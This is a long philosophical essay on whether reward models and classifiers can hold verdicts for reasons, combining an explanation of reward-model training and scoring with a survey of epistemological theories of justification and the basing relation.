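# Can a reward model or classifier hold its verdicts for reasons?

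## Verdicts, reasons and learned evaluators

A learned evaluator is a trained model that judges something else, for example by scoring an answer, labelling a piece of code or giving a preference between two replies. Developers use learned evaluators to train language models and to pick the best of several candidate answers, often where no person checks each item. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long disagreed about what it takes to hold a belief for a good reason. Whether an evaluator can hold a verdict for a good reason depends partly on what the evaluator computes and partly on what "for a reason" means.

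The AI developer Skywork documents its reward models, a common kind of learned evaluator, with a word problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. The problem is to find how many apples each person gets. Two answers correctly find that there are 9 apples to split. The first divides by 3 people and gives 3. The second divides by 2, leaving Jane out, gets 4.5 and reports 4. Skywork's model with 8 billion parameters correctly scores the first answer higher, at 13.6875 against −9.1875 for the second. For what reason did it do so?

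Several differences between the two answers could explain why the first scored higher. The first divides by the correct number of people and arrives at a whole number. The second contradicts itself, changing 4.5 apples to 4 from one sentence to the next. A model that responded only to the contradiction would rank this pair correctly but would miss a wrong answer that was self-consistent. The two scores don't show which of these differences the model responded to.

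### How a scalar reward model produces its number

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through many layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A final layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To build a scalar reward model, which maps a prompt and an answer to a single number and writes no reasons, developers take out that final layer and put a single linear head in its place. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a study of the internal workings of reward models that includes the Skywork model above, gives the head as

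r = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. In the Skywork model h has 4,096 entries. A toy version with three entries shows the arithmetic. Let w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = 0. An answer with hidden state (1, 0.3, 0.5) then scores 0.5 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.2, and an answer with hidden state (2, 1, 0.2) scores 1 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.4.

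The weights come from training on preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a judge preferred. The judges are human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). Skywork used about 80,000 pairs from public datasets and picked some of them using another reward model's scores.

The usual training objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that gives every item a hidden strength and treats observed preferences as noisy evidence of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the objective in two steps. Write r₁ for the score of the preferred answer and r₂ for the score of the rejected one. The probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference is

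P = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −log P

If the annotator preferred the toy answer that scored 1.2, the difference is 0.8, so P is about 0.69 and the loss about 0.37. If the annotator preferred the other answer, P is about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which widens the gap in the first case and narrows or reverses it in the second. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − P, so an unexpected preference changes the model more than an expected one (0.69 compared with 0.31 here).

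This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and the figure 13.6875 has no meaning on its own. Skywork's larger model, with 27 billion parameters, scores the same two answers at 0.5625 and −8.5. Its gap of about 9.06 corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 for the correct answer, and the smaller model's gap of 22.875 corresponds to a probability even closer to 1. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) points out that people nevertheless apply the trained model to single answers.

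The loss also contains no information about why the annotator preferred one answer. An annotator who checked the division and one who liked the layout supply the same signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and that preference data are not as authoritative as the labels in a mathematical dataset.

A classifier assigns each item to a class, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and is trained on labels for single items instead of rankings of pairs. The network and the linear head can be the same as in a reward model trained on rankings. The function σ turns the score directly into a probability p that the item belongs to the class, and the loss is −log p for an item that does belong and −log(1 − p) for one that does not. A classifier that gives a solution p = 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and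 2.30 if it is wrong. Adding a constant to every score would now change every probability, so a classifier's output can be read as a judgment of one item on its own. Outcome reward models are, in effect, classifiers that predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by a faulty step counts as correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that their training takes no account of errors in the reasoning.

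Experiments can partly show what such models respond to. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered parts of the input to reward models trained to predict whether maths solutions are correct. Deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps. They also used a small reward model to choose among 16 candidate solutions from a language model. Without selection, the language model averaged 64.4 per cent on four maths benchmarks. Selection raised the average to 66.5 per cent, or to 66.1 per cent when the reward model was given only the solutions.

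Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The whole benefit of selection was about two percentage points, so the comparison is rough. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones also changed the scores more than deleting the question did, so the models do use the question when they have it. But they can evidently judge a maths solution correctly without seeing the question. In the case of Jane's apples, then, the model may have marked the second answer down for contradicting itself, whatever the question was.

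### Justification and basing

Epistemologists have a vocabulary for judgements that are right for the wrong reason. Suppose Ana has read in the timetable at her bus stop that the last bus leaves at 11 p.m., and a driver has told her the same. She believes it, but only because eleven is her lucky number. Although her belief is true and she has excellent evidence for it, something is wrong with the way she holds it.

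Ana has *propositional justification*, which means she has good enough reasons for the belief, whether or not she holds it for those reasons. She would have this justification even if she had never thought about the last bus. Her belief lacks *doxastic justification*, which is the justification of a belief that a person actually holds. On the common picture, which Silva and Oliveira set out in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, a belief has doxastic justification when the person has sufficient reasons for it, holds it, and holds it in an appropriate connection with those reasons. Ana meets the first two conditions but not the third.

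Most epistemologists identify the connection with *basing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. Naming a belief's basis therefore explains why someone holds it, but many explanations of a belief do not name its basis. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, give the example of a woman who brews coffee every morning. Caffeine is mildly addictive, which may help explain why she does so, but her reason is that coffee helps her wake up, or that she likes it. Similarly, the reward model's weights, its training data and the arithmetic of its linear head all help explain the 13.6875, but it takes a further argument to show that any of them, or anything they respond to, is a reason for which the model gave that score.

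Bondy and Carter also distinguish being justified from being able to show that one is. A person may hold a belief for good reasons but be too nervous to give them when asked, or lack the concepts to express them. Another may hold a belief for bad reasons and, when questioned, find good ones that had played no role until then. Most epistemologists accept this distinction. If they are right, the fact that a scalar reward model writes no reasons does not prove that it has none, and the reasons another evaluator writes do not prove that its verdict is based on them.

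Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief based on a reason. On a doxastic account, the believer must have a further belief, a *meta-belief*, that the reason supports the first one. On a causal account, the reason must cause or sustain the belief in the right way. Reliabilism, a theory of justification that Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979, holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, even if that process takes in no reasons.

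### Verdicts as belief-like states

All of these views are about beliefs. Applying them to a verdict, meaning the evaluator's output on one item, assumes that a verdict is enough like a belief, and no settled theory supports that assumption. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial systems is controversial, partly because it encourages people to see human traits where there are none. Some theories identify belief by an internal representation of what the believer takes to be true, and others by a pattern of behaviour.

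The assumption can be defended by looking at what beliefs do. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) take a belief to be an attitude of regarding a proposition as true, and identify it chiefly by its function, which is to dispose an agent to reason and act as though the proposition were true. By that test, they count an algorithm's estimate that a defendant "scores a 5 on the criminal recidivism risk scale" as a belief. They add that their argument would lose little if it referred only to belief-like states. That wording is more cautious and suits evaluators better.

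A belief-like state must at least have content that can be true or false. For a classifier, the content is that a given solution is correct. For a scalar reward model, it has to be a comparison, such as that the first answer is better than the second, because only differences between the model's scores are meaningful. A scalar reward model fits Ma and Valton's test loosely in one respect. It only outputs a number, and the training program or selection routine that uses the number carries out any action that follows. Someone who finds this fit too loose may decline to assume that the verdict is a belief-like state. It then makes no sense to ask whether the verdict is justified, but a person who accepts an answer because of it still has an ordinary belief that needs justification.

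Another question is whose state the verdict is. Philosophers distinguish between the *personal* level, at which one attributes recognition, preference or judgement to a whole individual, and the *subpersonal* level, at which one attributes it to a part or mechanism inside the individual. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Zoe Drayson pairs a person recognizing a famous painting with the fusiform gyrus, a brain region, recognizing faces. She also pairs a person judging the winner of a competition with the early visual system judging depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969. On the standard view, it separates two levels of explanation, so the same process can figure in both.

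Drayson notes that some philosophers reserve the personal level for rational, reflective agents who are accountable for what they do, which would exclude infants, animals and artificial systems. Most cognitive scientists apply the term to any individual cognitive system. On this looser usage, a reward model could count as the individual, with its layers and linear head as the parts. But it may also be part of a larger product that drafts sixteen answers and shows the user one, and its verdict looks subpersonal relative to that product. Philosophers disagree about whether subpersonal states can be justified.

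### Three questions about a verdict

The question "Did the model have a good reason for that score?" combines three questions, and answering one may not answer the others.

One question is whether a verdict can be justified or unjustified at all. Something can be right or wrong without being either. For example, when a bathroom scale gives a wrong reading, most people would call the scale faulty rather than call the reading unjustified.

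Another question is whether the verdict is based on anything. A belief formed on a whim can be assessed, and most epistemologists would assess it badly because it has no basis. A reliabilist, though, can call a belief justified even if it isn't based on reasons. A state might also have a basis without being a belief. Korcz (2026), in *Notes to The Epistemic Basing Relation*, points to an argument by Jenkin that some perceptual states can be based on reasons. So even if a verdict is not really a belief, it might still have a basis.

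If a reward model prefers an answer because it is longer, and that counts as basing, then its verdict has a poor basis. Even good evidence is not enough for a good basis, as John Turri shows with a case that Silva and Oliveira discuss. Two jurors know the same four facts about a defendant: he had a motive, he had threatened the victim, several witnesses place him at the scene, and his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper reasons that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper also concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but she thinks they make his guilt likely because of a tea-leaf reading. Both jurors base their belief on sufficient evidence, but only Miss Proper's belief seems justified. A reward model could go wrong in a similar way over Jane's apples. It might respond to the division by three, the step that makes the first answer correct, but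 only because that step was common among the preferred answers in its training data.

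## The lawyer who trusts the cards: basing as seeing that the evidence supports the conclusion

Miss Improper, the juror with the tea leaves, had good evidence but misunderstood why it was good. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a lawyer who, by contrast, understands his evidence perfectly well but believes the conclusion because of something else. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, reports that most of the writing on basing has dealt with cases like this one. They have led some philosophers to adopt a doxastic account of basing.

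### The case and the argument from it

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, someone has committed eight murders. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, consults them and concludes that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a long, complicated line of reasoning that proves this, and recognizes that it succeeds. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. Only his faith in the cards, not the reasoning, is strong enough to overcome that wish.

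Lehrer thinks that the reasoning can nevertheless give the lawyer knowledge. His argument runs as follows:

1. The lawyer is justified in believing that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.
2. A belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason.
3. The lawyer's only good reason is the complicated line of reasoning.
4. So his belief is based on that reasoning.
5. The reasoning neither causes nor sustains his belief.
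6. So a belief can be based on a reason that neither causes nor sustains it.

If this is right, something other than causation connects the lawyer's belief to the reasoning. The obvious candidate is his recognition that the reasoning shows that his client is innocent.

Alvin Goldman rejected the first step. He wrote in 1979 that when he clearly imagines the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows or has a justified belief. Robert Audi argued for the same conclusion, as Korcz explains. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have falsely believed that his client was guilty. He would have believed the client innocent even if the client had been guilty. He would also have believed other falsehoods if the cards had indicated them, such as that the client's spouse was the murderer. It therefore looks like luck that his belief is true.

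Korcz replies that all of this depends on the cards' being unreliable. Suppose that they are completely reliable and that the lawyer knows it. Audi's complaints then lapse, and the complicated reasoning can still add to the lawyer's justification. But this reply weakens Lehrer's argument at another point. A lawyer with reliable cards has a second good reason, which does cause his belief, so the third step is false. One can agree that he is justified and still hold that his belief rests on the cards alone. Korcz also says that the lawyer's sincere recognition of the support indicates that the belief is based on the reasoning. Someone who already finds the doxastic account attractive will accept that, but Goldman would not. (Marshall Swain tried to keep both sides happy by counting a reason as a basis if it would have caused the belief in the absence of the actual cause.)

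Another motive for the doxastic account does not depend on the lawyer. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. Asked whether these are good reasons for thinking that a lawn has moles, the man replies that he has no idea and no views on the matter. Leite takes the bizarreness of this reply as evidence that a person who offers a consideration as a reason is committed to its being a good one. He also asks how considerations could be my reasons if I don't even regard them as reasons. The example is persuasive about people who give reasons when asked, but less so about belief in general, since, as Bondy and Carter point out, having a reason is different from being able to give it.

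### What the meta-belief has to do

Philosophers who find a meta-belief important give it quite different jobs. Joseph Tolliver's version, from 1982, is the boldest, because on it the reason need not cause anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it, a person bases belief b on reason r exactly when three conditions hold:

1. She believes b, and she believes r.
2. She believes that the truth of r is evidence for the truth of b.
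3. If she came to believe r for the first time now, she would become more confident that b is at least as likely as she currently takes it to be.

The third condition determines which belief rests on which. Suppose a physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates how long each swing takes. She knows she can calculate either figure from the other, so she takes each to be evidence for the other. Yet her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length, not the reverse. Tolliver claims that the third condition holds in only one direction. Learning the length would raise her confidence about the swing, but her figure for the swing could not raise her confidence about the length, because she calculated that figure from the length. On this account, Lehrer's lawyer does base his belief on the complicated reasoning.

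Audi's 1986 analysis has six conditions, which require both a meta-belief and a cause. The person believes the reason and the conclusion, and has the meta-belief that some relation of support connects them. Her belief in the reason and this meta-belief together fully explain why she accepts the conclusion. She is disposed to attribute her belief in the conclusion to them without first searching for reasons. They also produce or sustain that belief, neither by accident nor through some alien intermediary. Audi wants to distinguish a belief guided by a reason from one that is merely its effect. A driver who hears her brakes squeak may conclude that they are worn, but she does not conclude that she is being a nuisance unless she also thinks that squeaky brakes make one a nuisance. In Audi's view, the meta-belief explains why the squeak leads to one belief and not the other.

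Korcz doubts that a driver must see that the evidence supports the conclusion for us to explain where a belief about squeaking brakes leads. That belief already has limited causal powers, given everything else the driver believes, and these may be enough. Korcz also has a counterexample to the condition that people attribute their beliefs to the reasons they are based on. Wiley's head is full of images of roadrunners from all the books and films he has seen about them. Driving through the desert, he sees a small blur cross the road and concludes that it was a roadrunner, because he knows that most small blurs in that desert are. But he sincerely thinks that he saw the bird clearly, and if asked, he would say that instead of citing the reasons his belief is based on.

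The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Helen Longino with Audi, whereas Korcz takes her to hold that the meta-belief is enough by itself. Leite's position is clearer. He holds that the meta-belief is necessary but expressly denies that it is sufficient. For example, he believes that his driver's licence shows a United States address and that this is evidence that he lives there, but the licence is not why he believes he lives there. He thinks that to base a belief on a reason, a person must also take on a commitment, typically by drawing the conclusion from the reason or by sincerely citing the reason in its defence. Facts about what caused the belief do not establish such a commitment.

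On Ru Ye's 2020 account, a belief is based on a reason just in case the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person has the meta-belief that the reason supports it. When a litmus strip turns red, for example, a chemist concludes that the solution is acidic. The red strip can cause this belief only because she already believes that red litmus indicates acid. The lawyer's reasoning doesn't cause his belief, so on Ye's account, as on Audi's, his belief isn't based on that reasoning.

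On Korcz's own theory, from 2000, a belief can be based on a reason in two ways. In the first, the reason causes or sustains the belief through a chain made up only of inferences and of beliefs, perceptions and other such reasons, and the person has not rejected the reason. The second does not require such a chain from the reason to the belief. Instead, the person has a meta-belief that the reason is a good one, and no contrary meta-belief. The reason and the belief must both help to explain, through the same kind of chain, why she has that meta-belief. Critics call this an ad hoc combination of two theories. Korcz answers that basing is a matter of taking proper account of a reason, and that people can do this either by letting the reason move them or by reflecting on it.

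### Children and Ezekiel

Young children seem to believe things for reasons. A four-year-old who sees wet boots in the hall and concludes that her father is home has a reason, even if she lacks the concept of evidence needed to form Tolliver's second belief. But if basing requires that belief, she does not base her conclusion on the boots.

Paul Moser's account offers one solution. He requires that the reason sustain the belief and that the person associate the two, but the association can begin with a wordless awareness that the reason supports the belief, like her awareness of being thirsty before she thinks "I'm thirsty". This awareness must also dispose her to attend to that reason if she considers her evidence for the belief. Audi and Ye make similar allowances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a defender of Tolliver could do the same.

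Leite prefers to accept that very young children and most animals do not meet his requirement. Nothing guarantees, he says, that a two-year-old can have every kind of justification that an adult can. This answer is consistent, though it limits the doxastic account to a demanding, adult kind of justification. Moser's answer includes the children, but the less the awareness involves, the harder it is to distinguish from a plain tendency to go from wet boots to "Daddy's home".

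The objection from children is that requiring a meta-belief is too demanding. Another example suggests that having a meta-belief is also not enough for basing. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs, and Ezekiel accepts this. He now has a meta-belief that his belief in God is a good reason to believe that fire is hot, but surely his belief that fire is hot does not come to be based on his belief in God. Tolliver's third condition is unlikely to help, since someone who thinks that belief in God is evidence for all his other beliefs would presumably become more confident in them on coming to believe in God.

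Korcz's conditions on the origin of the meta-belief exclude Ezekiel's case. His meta-belief comes from Exidor's say-so, and neither his belief in God nor his belief about fire produced it in the right way. The lawyer's meta-belief comes from working through the evidence. This difference is plausible, but it makes the second route causal too, because the reason must cause the meta-belief even though it doesn't have to cause the belief itself.

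### Carroll's regress

The third objection goes back to a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a tortoise defeats Achilles by repeatedly asking for one more premise. It is easiest to see with a particular inference. Suppose that Maria is judging the two answers about Jane's apples and accepts two premises:

(1) The first answer divides the apples among the right number of people, and the second does not.

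(2) If the first answer divides the apples among the right number of people and the second does not, the first answer is better.

She is about to conclude:

(Z) The first answer is better.

On a doxastic account she must also believe that her premises support her conclusion. So she adds:

(3) If (1) and (2) are true, (Z) is true.

Now she has three premises. If she needs to see that her premises support her conclusion, she needs to see that these three do:

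(4) If (1), (2) and (3) are true, (Z) is true.

But that makes four premises, and she needs a (5) to connect them with (Z). Each line she adds is one more premise to reason from, and none of them takes her to the conclusion. If she had to complete the list before concluding (Z), she would never conclude it.

Leite answers that it is a mistake to list (3) as a premise. A logic student checking a proof uses rules to move from premises to other sentences, and the rules are not further premises. Likewise, the chemist infers that the solution is acidic from the fact that the litmus paper turned red. Her belief that red litmus is good evidence of acid guides her inference, but she does not infer from it. The requirement to see support applies only to what one reasons from, so it does not apply to this belief and no regress begins.

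Leite admits that ordinary causal tests don't reveal the difference. The chemist would drop her conclusion if she gave up her belief that the paper turned red, or if she stopped believing that red litmus indicates acid. He thinks examples make the difference clear enough that it needs no deeper explanation. Titus and Carter disagree in *What the Tortoise Should Do*. They argue that if the background belief influences the inference merely as a "widget", their word for a mechanism that produces beliefs without giving the believer any view of why they are appropriate, then the doxastic account has gained nothing over a causal one. If the chemist must instead regard the background belief as making her inference appropriate, she seems to need a further belief, and the regress starts again.

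Leite partly answers this worry by the end of his paper. He argues that no stock of representations could by itself get a person from premises to a conclusion. She needs abilities to recognize that one thing bears on another and to respond accordingly. He adds that these abilities must not always operate blindly. A responsible believer can also become conscious of her reasons, defend them and change her mind about them.

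### Inferring without knowing from what

Susanna Siegel thinks the requirement is mistaken even for adults. In one of her examples, you are waiting in line at the post office, listening to a clerk explain the cost of sending a package, and the clerk strikes you as kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her facial expressions, and the way she handles the packages, but you could not say so. In another, you stop after one slice of pepperoni pizza, when you usually eat three, and conclude that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, you are responding to its saltiness, its greasy look, its association with somebody you dislike who loves pepperoni, and moral arguments against eating meat that have suddenly struck you as forceful.

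*Inference without Reckoning* counts both the pepperoni case and the clerk case as inferences, because how good each conclusion is depends on what you drew it from. That your enemy likes pepperoni is a poor reason to find it disgusting, and the salt may be a better reason. A critic could reply that you must at least believe that something about the clerk shows she is kind. Siegel argues that the clerk's particular tone and gestures explain your conclusion, and that this general belief does not. The critic could also suggest that you represent those features as supporting the conclusion, in a way you can never become aware of. Siegel finds it hard to say what such a hidden state would add to your response to the features. In her view, a person can acknowledge rational support simply by responding to it.

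In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris takes the opposite view of such cases. He says that reading emotions from faces is not inference, because misreading a face is more like a visual illusion than a lapse in reasoning. We can criticize a bad inference as hasty or biased, and he thinks this makes sense only if the inference reflects the person's own view of her evidence. His view seems fair for some quick judgements about faces, but it is harder to apply to the pizza case, where holding a grudge against pepperoni does seem open to criticism.

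Siegel does not count every mental transition as an inference. A person may think about salt and then about pepper only because she associates the two, whether her first thought was that the soup needs salt or that salt keeps roads from freezing. Inference responds to a claim that can be true or false. This contrast suggests a test for a reward model. If a solution that says "Jane is included" and one that says "Jane is not included" get the same credit because both mention Jane, the model is responding to a word. If the credit changes as it should, the model meets one of the conditions that distinguish inference from association. Passing would not show that the model infers, because there are other conditions, which Siegel does not fully define.

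### Looking for a meta-belief in a reward model

A scalar reward model outputs a score and no text, so any meta-belief it has must be in its weights or its internal activity. The weights are the easiest place to look. In the toy head described earlier, with weights (0.5, −1, 2), a larger third entry in the hidden state raises an answer's score. Suppose this entry measures whether the answer divides by the right number of people. Does the weight of 2 represent that correct division supports a good verdict?

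On one view, a weight could count as a meta-belief, a belief that the evidence supports the conclusion. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, attributes to John Broome the idea that a person tacitly believes that her premises support her conclusion just because she is disposed to go from one to the other. A weight stores such a disposition. But having a weight of 2 is all there is to that entry's moving the score. If the weight counts as a meta-belief, then everything that moves a score comes with a meta-belief, and the requirement excludes nothing. Even the spring in a bathroom scale would have one, since its stiffness determines how the load moves the needle. Valaris makes a related objection about people, that a disposition to reason in a certain pattern must itself be explained by a state that makes the pattern rational from the person's own point of view.

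A separate internal state with the content that the third entry is good evidence would not help merely by being present, as Carroll's regress shows. The answer with hidden state (1, 0.3, 0.5) scored 1.2. If we add a fourth entry that stands for "the third entry is good evidence", with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.4, the score rises to 1.6. If the third entry had been 0 instead of 0.5, the score would have risen from 0.2 to 0.6. The new entry adds 0.4 in either case, so it is just one more premise and does not affect how the third entry counts.

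The fourth entry could instead multiply the third. When the fourth entry is 1, the third contributes 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the answer scores 1.2 as before. When it is 0, the third contributes nothing, and the answer scores 0.2. The fourth entry then works like Leite's inference principle, because it determines whether one thing bears on another. A linear head cannot multiply two entries, but earlier layers of a language model can do something similar, because there the effect of one part of the text depends on other parts. A model might therefore contain a state that makes correct division count when the task is arithmetic but count for little when the task is a poem about apples.

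Such a state would be a much better candidate than a weight. Whether it represents support or is only a more elaborate widget would depend on how it behaved. There would be some reason to credit it with content that can be true or false if it tracked a feature's real relevance across unfamiliar tasks, and if researchers could find cases where it got that relevance wrong and the verdict went wrong as a result. Xu and colleagues' finding that scores change when the numbers in a question change does not settle this, since that could happen with or without such a state.

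A state that merely repeats the prompt would not be enough either. Suppose a developer begins every prompt with "Judge answers by their arithmetic." The network may well encode that sentence. If layout still determines its scores, the network is in something like Ezekiel's position, because what it encodes about its reasons came from someone else and has nothing to do with how it reached its verdict.

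Shea starts from the difference between a thought that seems to follow from the one before and a thought that merely turns up. He proposes that an inference comes with a feeling of reliability, a simple signal of confidence that requires no concept of evidence or belief. Two inferences about a card show how this feeling can vary. In the first, if the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom. In the second, if the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom, so it is not blue at the top. Both are valid, but the second feels less secure to most people.

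The feeling attaches to the step from premises to conclusion. Psychologists have mostly studied the feeling that a conclusion is right, which also depends on how plausible or familiar the conclusion is. They have found comparable signals in perception and memory, where people's confidence roughly tracks their accuracy and affects whether they will pay for more information. Shea models his account on these results and hypothesizes that inferential steps have such a signal of their own. He thinks that experience tunes the feeling, that it makes a person more or less likely to stop and reconsider, and that its content is roughly "this transition is reliable". His account also avoids Carroll's regress, because the feeling arises automatically with the step and is in good order if it is reliable, so no further feeling is needed to support it.

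A reward model's verdicts come with a probability that one answer is the preferred one (0.69 for the toy pair). This number fits Shea's description badly, even though it looks like confidence, because it concerns the conclusion and so resembles the feeling of rightness. It is also calculated outside the network, from the difference between the scores the model gives each answer separately. A selection routine could send close calls to a human, but then the routine, rather than the model, would be doing the reconsidering.

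An internal signal that tracked how reliably the network handles a certain kind of text would be closer. Researchers could look for one, and it would not need to involve any concepts. But it would have little to do in a scalar model, which cannot pause or ask for information and outputs only one number. A score lowered because of uncertainty looks exactly like a score lowered because the answer is worse. Shea also takes epistemic feelings to be conscious. And Valaris would reject even the human version as a substitute for a meta-belief. In his example, Tom thinks that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and mean that death is near. The spots happen to be a symptom of a fatal disease, so they are evidence of approaching death, just as they seem to Tom to be. His belief is still unjustified, because he has no good grounds for taking them that way. Valaris concludes that whatever links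 evidence to conclusion must itself be open to assessment as justified or unjustified, whereas a signal of this kind can only be reliable or unreliable.

### Which versions leave room for the model

Leite's version excludes a scalar reward model because the model cannot defend a score, consider a challenge to it or commit itself to a reason. Leite would presumably say of the model what he says of toddlers and dogs. Tolliver's version also excludes it, because his third condition requires an estimate of how likely it is that one's own estimate is high enough. The toy model outputs 0.69 for a pair of answers but doesn't estimate how likely it is that the true figure is at least 0.69. Moser requires that the believer would find her reason if she turned her attention to her evidence, and a scalar model has no way to turn to its evidence for a score.

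Ye's account requires a belief that the feature supports the verdict, and that belief must explain why the feature causes the verdict. The multiplying state described above would play the right causal role, but whether it counts as a belief, even a wordless one, is an open question. If Longino's version requires both a cause and a meta-belief, which is the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, it depends on the same question. Many annotators prefer the first answer about the apples because they think correct division makes an answer better, and their preferences shape the weights. Their belief therefore helps explain why correct division raises the score, but Ye's account requires the belief to be the model's own.

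Korcz's second route requires the verdict to help cause the meta-belief about it. This can't happen in a scalar reward model, because the score is the last thing the network computes. No earlier layer contains the verdict in any form either, because the verdict is that one answer is better than another, and the network reads only one answer at a time.

His first route is still available to the model, because it requires no meta-belief. It does require that the reason has not been rejected, but a model without meta-beliefs meets this condition trivially, since rejecting a reason means believing that it is no longer a good one. Audi's condition about attributing one's belief to one's reasons excludes the model if its verdicts rest on other beliefs, but he does not require a meta-belief when a belief rests on a perceptual state. Someone who thinks that the hidden state is more like seeing an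 answer than like holding opinions about it could use this exception. In both cases, the model's verdict has a basis only if some feature of the answer causes it in the right way.

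## A reward model that scores two answers: basing as the right kind of cause

A causal account of basing suits a scalar reward model much better than a doxastic one, because it doesn't require the model to have a meta-belief, and something about an answer must cause its score. The difficulty is explaining what it takes for a reason to cause a belief "in the right way".

Causal accounts usually treat reasons as states of the believer, such as beliefs, perceptions and pains. Such a state can produce a belief or sustain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining reason to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. Philosophers disagree about whether the reason has to last as long as the belief. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have forgotten where they learned it, yet their belief seems justified. A scalar reward model avoids this complication because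 it calculates each score afresh and stores none of them.

### The spilled tea

Alvin Plantinga gives an example of a belief that helps to cause another without being its basis. He suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, and then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause this belief, but it is not his evidence for it.

Philosophers call such a route from one state to another a *deviant causal chain*. A causal account has to exclude deviant chains without also excluding ordinary reasoning. Moser requires that the cause be "nondeviant" but doesn't explain what makes it so. Korcz's rule that the chain may contain only inferences and reasons excludes the falling cup, but he admits that it is hard to say exactly which events qualify. John Turri requires the reason to cause the belief in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive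 traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. Single steps in the tea story may manifest such traits, but the whole route from Sylvia to the sore leg does not.

### McCain's three conditions

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, offers a more exact solution. He adopts James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if an *intervention* on X would change Y. An intervention is a change that alone sets the value of X and affects Y only through X.

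McCain needs two kinds of cause, which he illustrates with a fire. Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but a short circuit in the wiring makes a spark, which starts a fire. The short circuit is an *actual cause* of the fire, because without it there would have been no fire. It is not a *direct cause*, because once we fix whether there is a spark, changing the wiring makes no further difference. The device is a direct cause, because in a room with oxygen and no spark, a fire would depend on whether the device worked. It is not an actual cause of this fire, because it failed. The spark is both an actual cause and a direct cause.

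When an effect has two causes and either would have been enough, removing one of them changes nothing. So before testing one cause, McCain lets us set the others to any values that would not by themselves have changed the outcome. He calls these values their *redundancy range*. If removing the cause then changes the outcome, it was an actual cause.

A person's belief is based on her reasons, in the sense that doxastic justification requires, when three conditions hold:

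1. Each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each of them is also an actual cause of it.
3. The reasons are strong enough together. If we switched off all the other direct causes, she would still hold the belief.

In the tea story, if we hold the scald fixed and change whether Plantinga believes he sees Sylvia, he still believes that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia fails the first condition because it is not a direct cause. The pain meets all three conditions. McCain's account also rules out basing in a case where Sally's good reasons for a belief make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought makes her adopt the belief.

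The third condition matters when a good reason is not the only influence on a belief. Suppose Sally has a good reason for a belief and also badly wants it to be true, and either would be enough to make her believe it. McCain concludes that her belief is based on her reason, because she would still hold it without the wish. He adds that wishes and other dubious influences probably affect many of our beliefs, so an account that disqualified every such belief would mean that few people are justified in believing much.

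### Long chains of reasoning

McCain rules out deviant causal chains by requiring that a belief's basis cause it directly. Suppose Rosa sees that the baker's shutters are down, infers that the shop is closed, and concludes that there will be no bread for dinner. If we hold fixed her belief that the shop is closed, changing her belief about the shutters doesn't affect whether she expects bread. On McCain's account, then, her belief about the bread isn't based on her belief about the shutters. Yet if someone asked her why she expects no bread, she might well mention the shutters.

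McCain replies that Rosa's belief about the bread still depends on the shutters for its justification. She bases it on her belief that the shop is closed, which must itself be justified, and she bases that belief on the shutters. This reply explains how the belief about the bread can be justified, but it still doesn't count the shutters among Rosa's reasons for that belief, as most people would.

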